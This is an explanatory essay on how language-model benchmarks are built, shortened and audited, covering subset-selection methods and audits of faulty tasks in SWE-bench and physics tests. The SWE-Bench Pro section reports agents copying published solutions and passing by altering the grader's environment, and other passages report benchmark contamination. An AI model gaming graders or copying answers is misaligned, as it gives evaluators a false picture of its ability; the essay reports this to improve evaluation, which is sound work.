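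So the profiles do carry over to new tests, but much of what they predict comes from general difficulty and a handful of demands.

### How much another subject adds

Someone who favours a deep test of one subject can reply that a second subject often repeats the information in the first. *BenchScope* measures this overlap with

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one independent direction in the models' results. The value is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same way and 6 if six tests are unrelated and vary equally. For the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, it was 1.7. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning collection BBH, had a rank correlation of 0.96. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects together had a value of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics rankings had a correlation of 0.99.

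Other collections of models also show one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for five benchmarks, though with only 19 models.

The number of separate abilities is less settled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors and an average correlation of 0.56 between tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites two other studies. One found a general factor and an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models. The other found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, but it counted any factor that explained more variance than a single benchmark would, which can happen by chance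 with so few models. Zhou and colleagues think that much of the disagreement between the earlier studies comes from their different samples of models.

Even when two tests are highly correlated, a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. With a correlation of 0.73, models that tie on one test would still show about 68% of the usual spread in scores on the other. Despite the redundancy among the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests, the model with the best average ranked 441st in mathematics.

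Correlations between tests across a wide range of models may also be a poor guide to the strongest few. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the test, and that across the full range of models the variance of general ability is three times that of the specific skill. Two tests then have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the variance of general ability is only a tenth as large among the leading models, the correlation falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.23, because those models differ mainly in their specific skills.

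*BenchScope* offers some support for this. It ranked the leaderboard's models by average score and examined them in groups of 500. The effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The leaderboard is older and these are open models, so the pattern may not hold for today's frontier models, but it is a reason not to drop a subject just because its scores usually track another's.

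A designer who wants breadth gains more from adding a new kind of work than from adding another school subject. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30. In BigCodeBench, a programming test, 100 tasks that used one software library had almost as many dimensions as 100 tasks from seven libraries (18 against 19), because the variety came from the logic of the tasks rather than the number of libraries.

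### Choosing a design for the question

A few tests with little overlap are enough for an overall comparison if each has enough problems to keep sampling error small. The result still depends on each test's weight. When *BenchScope* gave the leaderboard's six tests random weights, the top model changed in 38% of trials. No set of weights is right for everyone, so a buyer should choose weights that match the intended work.

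To look for weaknesses, a test must cover many subjects, with enough problems in each. Suppose a model averages 70% but would get only 50% in one subject. Detecting that shortfall 80% of the time takes about 43 problems in that subject, or about 600 across 14 subjects. This coverage is needed even when scores in different subjects are highly correlated, because a weakness is a departure from the usual pattern. The evaluator should also retest any apparent weakness on new problems, because with 14 independent checks at the 5% level, a model with no weakness would still fail at least one about half the time.

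A narrow test is the better choice for finding the limit of one ability. Its problems should require progressively more of that ability, without large gaps in difficulty, and little else. If a hard reasoning problem also requires an obscure fact, a failure doesn't show whether the model lacked the reasoning or the fact. Adding more subjects would make the cause harder to find.

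## The case for small tests chosen by statistics from large ones

An evaluator can build a short test by collecting thousands of problems, running a group of calibration models on all of them, and using the results to select the few most informative problems. Later models take only those. At its best, this approach keeps much of the coverage of a large pool with far fewer attempts, and it leaves out problems that every model solves.

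The savings matter most to developers, who test a model many times while they train it. *DatBench* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that evaluation used nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training stages of OLMo 3, an open model.

### How to choose a fixed subset

Every method begins with a table that records which calibration models solved which problems. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes two methods from 2024 that later studies often use for comparison. One of them, Anchor Points, groups the problems on which the calibration models behave alike and keeps the most central problem of each group. A new model's estimated score is its average on these problems, weighted by group size. If a benchmark has three groups of 600, 300 and 100 problems, a model that solves the problems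 chosen from the first and third groups gets an estimate of 70%.

The other method, tinyBenchmarks, fits an item response model and then groups the problems by their fitted parameters, such as difficulty and discrimination. It also uses the fit to predict how the new model would do on the problems it wasn't given, and blends that prediction with the weighted average.

Both methods look for representative problems. An evaluator can instead look for the problems with the most Fisher information, the measure of how much one result tells about a model's ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* compares two ways of doing this. The total method adds up each problem's information over all the calibration models and keeps the problems with the highest totals. The marginal method builds the subset one problem at a time, each time adding the problem that most reduces

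Σ 1 / √(information so far),

which is the sum of the standard errors of the calibration models' abilities.

The two methods can differ greatly in how well they measure strong models. Suppose that each X problem provides information of 0.25 about a weak model and 0.02 about a strong one, while each Y problem provides 0.02 about the weak model and 0.20 about the strong one. The total method ranks every X problem (0.27) above every Y problem (0.22). After ten X problems, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.63 for the weak model and 2.24 for the strong one. An eleventh X problem would reduce the sum of these errors by 0.13, but a Y problem would reduce it by 0.66, so the marginal method would select Y. If most calibration models are weak, the total method can fill a subset with problems that hardly measure the strong ones.

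The fixed subsets in that study cut the cost of six safety benchmarks by between 80% and 99.8%. A subset counted as successful if it reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten models that were not used to select it.

### How an adaptive test works

An adaptive test chooses different problems for each model. In Fluid Benchmarking, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, the evaluator first estimates every problem's difficulty and discrimination from the calibration models' results. The new model then gets the most informative problem for a starting guess of its ability. A correct answer raises the estimate and a wrong one lowers it, and the next problem is the most informative one at the new estimate. This repeats until the model has answered a set number of problems or the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. The estimate is more precise because the chosen problems discriminate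 well and are close to the model's level.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models of 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using between 61 and 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each. On six benchmarks, they compared it with two simpler methods that used random samples of problems. The first measured plain accuracy on the sample, and the second converted the results into an ability estimate.

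They used three measures. Rank distance is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test the same ability. Noise is how much the result jumps from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall improvement. Steadiness is the rank correlation between checkpoint order and results, so it reaches 1 if each checkpoint does better than the one before.

| Measure | Problems | Random, accuracy | Random, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
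|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Noise (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 500 problems, Fluid Benchmarking still halved the noise. Using the ability estimate alone did not reduce the noise, so the reduction came from how the method chose problems. The improvement in rank distance came mostly from the ability estimate and was almost gone with 500 problems.

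The steadiness figures are the evidence that the method resists saturation. On HellaSwag, OLMo2-7B's accuracy levelled off in the last 30% of training, while its estimated ability kept rising. Over the whole run, steadiness was 0.91 with random problems and 0.99 with adaptive ones. The benchmark evidently still had problems that could detect the improvement, but averaging over 500 random problems hid it. However, this compares successive versions of fairly weak models, so it doesn't show that the method can separate today's leading models.

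Some apparent resistance to saturation comes only from a change of scale. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking* reports that their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of estimated ability. Converting the raw scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), puts those two models 3.8 units apart without using which prompts they failed. An ability estimate adds information beyond the raw score only when it gives some problems more weight than others.

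That weighting helps keep out faulty problems, which often have low discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU problems, random samples contained 0.75 mislabelled problems on average, and adaptive ones contained 0.01. Adaptive tests can also vary in length, stopping once the standard error falls to a chosen level. Using this rule, Hofmann and colleagues found that one model needed about 20 problems early in training and more than 80 midway through.

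*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) adapts the method to rank several models at once. The procedure keeps testing only neighbouring pairs whose order is still uncertain, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. In trials on summaries, translations and other tasks with graded scores, it ranked groups of four models using about 2% of the problems. Its average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.75, meaning about one pair in eight was in the wrong order. With the same budget, a fixed subset reached 0.71 and random problems 0.62.

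The adaptive procedure was barely more accurate than the fixed subset, and each did best on four of the nine measures. Its larger advantage is that it can leave two models unranked. It marked 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% in the full evaluation, and ordered 99% of the remaining pairs correctly.

### Reproducing a score or separating the leaders

A subset that reproduces a benchmark's scores can still fail to separate the best models. Suppose the leading models all solve 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems, none solves another 100, and they differ only on the last 100. Model A solves 60 of those and model B solves 40, so their full scores are 86% and 84%. A 10-problem subset that mirrors the benchmark has eight problems that all the models solve, one that none solves, and one from the last 100. Both models will score 80% or 90%, close to their full scores, but any difference between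 them depends on a single problem. Ten problems drawn from the last 100 would give expected scores of 60% and 40%, which are far from the full scores but separate the models much better.

A subset can also estimate scores inaccurately and still rank models correctly. If it overestimates two models by 5 points each, their order stays the same. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found that with 100 problems from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling did, but could reliably rank models that were closer together in score than random sampling could.

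A high rank correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence that a subset can separate the strongest models. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a group includes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, even a random subset soon gets most of the ranking right, because the size differences are so large.

### How small a gap a tiny subset can rank

Yauney and colleagues measured the second aim directly. They used hundreds of models with known scores to find the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset puts two models in the right order at least 80% of the time. With 10 problems, the best method, Anchor Points, needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on the reasoning collection BBH and 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5 points and random sampling 20.

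The advantage of careful selection disappears as the subset grows. From about 250 problems, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could rank models 2 points apart. Anchor Points fell behind at 1,000 problems, where nearly half of its groups contained a single problem and the largest tenth held half the benchmark, so some of the chosen problems represented a great many others.

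These gaps are small compared with those in the earlier calculations for 25 problems, partly because putting models in the right order is a more lenient standard than finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance of the right order requires an expected gap of 0.84 standard errors, while an 80% chance of a significant result requires 2.80. An evaluator with only the subset's results would often have the right order but lack good evidence that it was right.

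Models of similar strength are harder to tell apart. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 problems, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to tell two models apart, but 51% of the pairs were closer than that. With 1,000 problems, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were still too close. For comparison, the five best models on MATH-500 were all within 1 point of one another.

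### Regression and random sampling

Bowyer and colleagues argue that much of the psychometric modelling is unnecessary, because estimating a full score from a few results is an ordinary regression problem. Their predictor is a form of ridge regression, which learns a weight for each chosen problem and penalises large weights to avoid fitting the quirks of a few dozen calibration models. It can also give weight to pairs of problems, since solving both may be more informative than the two results taken separately. Replacing only the prediction rules of Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks with this regression made both methods more accurate.

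They also propose a simple way to choose the problems. It starts with the problem whose results are most informative about the full score, then keeps adding informative problems that overlap little with those already chosen. With 30 calibration models and 5% of the problems, this method combined with the regression gave smaller errors and better rankings than the alternatives on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. With very few calibration models, tinyBenchmarks had smaller errors.

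An even simpler method does nearly as well when past results are scarce. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 70 benchmarks, with five calibration models for each. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on the 44 text benchmarks.

| Method | 2% of problems | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 |
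| Random sampling | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 |

BestRand is their own improvement on random sampling. The evaluator draws 400 problems at random to get a subset of 100, and runs five models on all 400. A computer then draws 128 random subsets of 100 from the 400 and keeps the one where the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on all 400. The search takes almost no extra computation because it reuses the same results. The comparison favours BestRand because five calibration models are too few for the methods that learn from past results. Ling and colleagues found that the best of those methods catch up when they have hundreds of models to learn from.

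The paper also explains why random subsets are usually close but sometimes far off. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. If a random subset happens to be easy, every model's score rises, and evaluating more models doesn't average out the error. BestRand works mainly by rejecting subsets that are too easy or too hard. But raising every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order, so BestRand mostly helps reproduce scores and may help little in separating the leaders.

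### Improving the problems before choosing them

Selection can only find good problems already in the pool. Joshi and colleagues, at the data-curation company DatologyAI, also change and remove problems before selecting any. They worked on 33 datasets that test models on images and text, using 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

They began with multiple-choice questions, which reward guessing. Where possible, they removed the options and had another model judge the free answer. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Where a question needed its options, they asked it several times with the options reordered and gave credit only if the model was right every time. With four options and four orders, a model that guesses each time has a 0.4% chance of getting credit, instead of 25%.

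Removing the answer options makes each question better at telling models apart. Suppose two models know the answers to 10% and 20% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest. Their expected scores are 32.5% and 40%, and detecting the difference takes about 314 questions by the earlier formula for 1.96 standard errors. Without options, about 96 are enough. The benefit is smaller for strong models, which seldom guess. For two models that know 90% and 95% of the answers, removing the options reduces the number only from 288 to 211.

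Next, the team removed questions that models could answer without seeing the image, such as one about the colour of a toilet. This eliminated 72% of the general questions. They then had GPT-5.2 check every question that all 27 models had failed, along with its reference answer, and discarded any that it found ambiguous, wrongly labelled or impossible to read at the given resolution. This removed 42% of the questions on spatial reasoning, mostly because of poor resolution, and 24% of MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The check could miss a wrong reference answer if even one model had happened to match it, and a judge model may reject sound questions that it doesn't understand.

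Finally, they ranked the remaining questions by how strongly solving each one correlated with doing well overall. They define a test's discriminative power as the sum of these correlations, and they report that 40% of the questions kept about 90% of it. That result was almost guaranteed, because they measured the subset with the same statistic they had used to choose it, on the same models. With only 27 models, an estimated correlation can easily be off by 0.2, so some questions ranked highly by luck. It would be fairer to evaluate the subset on models that had no part in the selection.

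Even so, the whole process greatly widened the range of scores, from 65–80% on the general questions to 10–65% on the final test. The final test also ran 13 times faster, on average across all the subject groups. Joshi and colleagues expect the most useful questions to be different for larger models.

### Models stronger than any in the data

All these methods learn from existing models, but the evaluator usually wants to measure a new one. If the new model is stronger than every calibration model, the evaluator has no results from models at its level to show which problems would be informative.

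If none of Hofmann and colleagues' 102 calibration models solved a problem, the results show that it was too hard for all of them, but not by how much. Fluid Benchmarking in effect assigns the same maximum difficulty to all such problems. It would quickly move a stronger model on to them and then have no good basis for choosing among them or for giving more credit for the hardest. A fixed subset may leave them out, because a problem with the same result for every calibration model looks uninformative. The stronger model might then solve everything in the subset, and the evaluator would learn only that its ability is above the measured range.

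The estimates become unreliable even before a model leaves that range. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, which used 12 models and 29,309 problems, 88.0% of the problems provided almost no information (below 0.0001) at the strongest model's level, and 70.2% provided almost none at the weakest model's level. Averaging over the uncertainty in each problem's difficulty reduced these shares to 6.5% and 9.3%. For a problem with a discrimination of 1, information that low requires a success rate above 99.99% or below 0.01%, and 12 models are too few to estimate a rate that precisely. Most of the problems that looked useless for the strongest model may therefore have been informative.

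Choosing problems by these estimates did worse than choosing at random. Plain accuracy on 200 problems chosen by fitted information had a Kendall correlation of 0.53 with the full ranking. Averaging over the uncertainty raised this to 0.77, but randomly chosen problems gave about 0.87. The comparison favors random sampling because the full ranking came from the same fitted model, not from an outside measure of ability.

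The paper also reports that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models were confidently separated. With that many problems, a plain accuracy score would have a standard error of less than half a point. The wide uncertainty therefore probably comes from the method and the small number of models, and it doesn't show that the two models in each of the other 64 pairs were equally able.

Selection can be less accurate when the new models differ from the old ones. Ling and colleagues built subsets from low-scoring models and used them to estimate the scores of high-scoring ones. The average error was 2.0 points for random sampling, 2.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.6 for Anchor Points. Results were similar when they built subsets from older models and estimated the scores of newer ones. BestRand remained the most accurate, with an error of about 1.7 points in both cases, probably because it uses past results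 only to check a random sample.

Regression has a related weakness. Bowyer and colleagues found that their predictions were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and they advise against using their subsets on models much better or worse than the calibration models. Pulling the highest scores towards the average can also shrink the gaps between the leading models.

An adaptive test works better than a fixed subset on unfamiliar models, as long as its difficulty estimates still hold. Balkır and colleagues calibrated their method on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other families. A fixed subset ranked them perfectly on five of nine measures but got most of the order wrong on both measures of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and there was no sign of the failure in its results. The adaptive method did much better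 on TruthfulQA, and its average correlation over all nine measures was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the fixed subset. These figures are rough because, with only three models, one reversed pair changes a correlation by 0.67. The trial also didn't include models stronger than the whole calibration group.

Hofmann and colleagues recommend running the new models on the full pool and fitting the estimates again, but then the small test no longer saves work on the models that matter most. Balkır and colleagues estimate that calibration saves more work than it takes only after about 70 later evaluations on the same dataset. A developer with hundreds of checkpoints will soon reach that number, but someone comparing a handful of frontier models may never reach it.

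Joshi and colleagues instead reserve up to 20% of each subset for questions that no calibration model solved but that GPT-5.2 judged to be sound. These questions leave room for stronger models to score higher, but the method depends on GPT-5.2's judgment, because all 27 calibration models can fail a question either because it is very hard or because its reference answer is wrong.

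## Whether the hardest problems are difficult or faulty

A problem is broken if it has a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous statement or a faulty grader. As models improve, a failure becomes more likely to come from a broken problem, because better models solve more of the valid problems while the broken ones remain.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, and 50 of them are broken so that no model passes them. A model that solves half of the 950 valid problems fails 525 problems in all, and about 10% of those failures are on broken problems. For a model that solves 95% of the valid problems, that share is about 51%.

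| Valid problems solved | Score | Failures | Broken share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 525 | 10% |
| 95% | 90.3% | about 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | about 60 | 84% |

If a share b of the problems is broken and a model solves a share v of the valid ones, broken problems make up a share b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − v)) of its failures.

The effective ceiling, the highest score that correct work alone can earn, is 95% in this example. A model that scores 90.3% has fewer than 5 points left to gain, rather than the almost 10 it would have if the ceiling were 100%.

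Selecting hard problems makes this worse. If a designer builds a new test from the 98 problems that the better model failed, about half of them are broken, so the test's effective ceiling is 49%. That model, which scored 90.3% on the old test, would start near zero on the new one, and the new test would appear to have more headroom than it has.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found evidence that many of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, are faulty. Each task gives an AI agent a code repository and a description of a bug, then runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. The tests come from the code change that originally fixed the bug, so they may require details that the description doesn't mention. Aggarwal and Hu had two models judge whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged a task when both models judged that some would fail.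 On tasks that people had already classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the benchmark, it flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved.

A judge model might mistake difficulty for unfairness, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 failed fixes. With the looser tests, 61% passed. But looser tests also let some wrong fixes through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. The difference suggests that many of the failed fixes on flagged tasks were correct, though fewer than 61%.

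### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

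In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A correct solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

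The figure of 59.4% applies only to tasks that gave o3 trouble. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no correct solution could pass any of them and the other 418 tasks were sound, the effective ceiling would be about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, but noted that this estimate depends partly on how much a reviewer expects a programmer to infer from the repository's conventions.

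OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added this parameter. The model could have learned this from the release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still passed by using a detail that the task didn't provide.

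For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The published examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

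*The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports a more systematic sign of memorisation. Given only the description of a fault, models named the file containing it with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% for repositories outside the benchmark. Part of the gap may come from clearer descriptions or more predictable file names in the benchmark's repositories.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

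### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 longer programming tasks, 731 of them public. Scale AI said it had chosen code that models had not trained on. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the new test because it expected a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed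 each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

Some of the faults were the same as before, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that left out a requirement. Other descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. But the audit also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which makes scores too high. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more faults than either count shows.

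Scale AI and its partners have since repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, so 480 is not a count of tasks that were broken in OpenAI's sense. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

One repaired task shows how a fault can look like difficulty. The task was to scan installed applications, and the hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions never said to remove the ".app" ending. Two of the four systems in the team's audit followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app". No system had ever solved the task before the team added a sentence about removing the ending, but all five systems they tried afterward solved it.

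### How a score can exceed the effective ceiling

If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, its effective ceiling should be near 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers found 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified faulty, which implies a ceiling near 84%. Yet Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released*, a newsletter report from June 2026, gives Anthropic's Mythos 5 a score of 95.5%. A model with that score fails only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty ones.

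Part of the explanation is that weak tests don't lower the ceiling, since a correct solution passes them too. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. If those tasks aren't counted as faulty, the ceiling is about 75% to 77%. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults.

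A task with an overly strict test is unfair but not always impossible. The test rejects some correct solutions but accepts those that happen to make the same choice as the original programmer, which models can often guess because it is the most natural one. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four supposedly sound tasks for requiring details such as an exact error message or the order of a list, yet almost all the leading submissions had passed them.

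Models can also remember the missing detail, as with `edit_only`, or look it up. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model with internet access had copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task test. In other runs, agents passed by altering the grader's environment, so the team now grades each solution in a fresh copy of that environment.

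An effective ceiling calculated from an audit is therefore an estimate of the highest score a model could reach honestly. A score above it is a reason to inspect the successes and to recheck the tasks the auditors called broken.

### The physics audit

Physics tests seemed to show a large gap between models and experts. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges, and 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In September 2026, a Yale-led team audited six benchmarks, tested the models again, and reported that most of the gap came from faulty questions and grading (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Sol.

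| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

Specialists wrote the questions in the top three benchmarks, while the other three draw mostly on existing exercises and examinations.

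The reviewers assigned each case to one of three causes. They recorded a benchmark error if the question or the reference answer was defective. If both were sound, they recorded a grader error when the model's answer was correct and a model error when it was wrong.

For HLE-Physics and the three benchmarks of existing exercises, the reviewers examined only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. They attributed 143 of these failures to benchmark errors, 95 to grader errors and 12 to the model.

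Some of the errors are easy to verify. One question in HLE-Physics asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄). Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, yet the reference answer was −√2. The model's answer was 2 − √2. PHYBench gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though its reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. A CritPt question asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

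### What changed besides the errors

The scores before and after the audit are not directly comparable, because the team changed the questions and the grading as well as correcting mistakes.

On HLE-Physics, the team removed the 86 questions with benchmark errors, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. If the model had also failed all 86 in the scored runs, removing them would alone have raised its score from 47.3% to about 82%. The score actually rose to 78.7%. The removals could therefore account for the whole rise, which is only as reliable as the judgment that those 86 questions were faulty.

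Removing faulty questions matters much less on PHYBench. Dropping all 13 could raise the score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so nearly all of the rise to 90.2% came from better grading. This makes the result easier to trust, since anyone can check whether two formulas are equal.

CritPt changed the most. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, had run the original 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had experts for only 56 of them and could not obtain the official answers, so their reviewers worked out new answers. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on those 56 before any repairs. Repairing 19 questions and dropping 2 added only 5 points.

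The missing 14 challenges can't explain all of the jump from 32.3% to 82.6%. Even if the model had failed every one of them, its score on the full set would have been about 66%. The rest of the increase must come from the new answers, the new grader or differences in how the two groups ran the model. Without the official answers, nobody outside CritPt can say how much each contributed. A separate correction of CritPt by Anthropic produced a similarly high score for one of its own models, which makes a major error by the Yale team less likely.

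The reviewers could also have been too generous to the model. On the four benchmarks where they examined only failures, they saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, either of which could have influenced them. Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56, which a third person settled. In 34 of those disagreements, both reviewers agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only on whether the question or the grader was. In the other 22, one reviewer had blamed the model. Even if all 22 were model errors, the model would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures, so the main finding would still hold.

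### Why auditing only failures raises scores

An auditor who examines only failures can find correct answers that the grader rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted. Ansari and colleagues left 252 accepted answers on the four benchmarks unreviewed. If a reference answer was wrong and the model made the same mistake, the model's answer still counted as correct. The team reviewed every question in CMT-Benchmark and in its part of CritPt, regardless of the model's answer, which reduces this bias there.

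Programming tests can also make large errors in the other direction, by accepting wrong fixes. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. Their own correction, which loosened strict tests, would add at most 12 points to any of those submissions. Someone who made only one of these corrections could conclude that the models were much better or much worse than their scores, depending on which one they made.

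Newer tests have lenient graders too. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks. The auditors removed one block of changes from each task's reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks the incomplete solution still got full marks. Some of the removed blocks may not have mattered to the task, but a third of the tasks is enough to be a concern.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tries to catch both kinds of error before release. Each of the 100 programming tasks has a reference solution that must get full marks, while the unchanged code must get none. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions, and the grader must classify each one correctly. These checks matter because Pigott selected the final tasks for their difficulty to frontier models, and selecting for difficulty also picks out broken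 problems.

### Finding broken problems from patterns of results

Expert review is expensive, so it helps to know which problems to check first. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for problems that strong models fail and weaker ones pass.

Their method starts from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average contains everything the results reveal about a model's ability, the one-parameter item response model must hold, meaning that a single ability underlies all the results. Models that solve one problem should then be at least as likely as the rest to solve any other problem, and success on each problem should go with a higher total score. A problem that breaks either rule is suspicious.

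For example, suppose 80 models attempt problems A and B. Ten solve both, 30 solve only A, 30 solve only B and 10 solve neither. The sign of

(both × neither) − (only A × only B) = 10 × 10 − 30 × 30 = −800

is negative, so solving A makes a model less likely to solve B. The method turns each such table into a tetrachoric correlation. This treats each result as a pass mark on a hidden continuous scale and estimates how closely the two scales are related. One negative pair proves little, but if B has a low average correlation with all the other problems, an expert should look at it.

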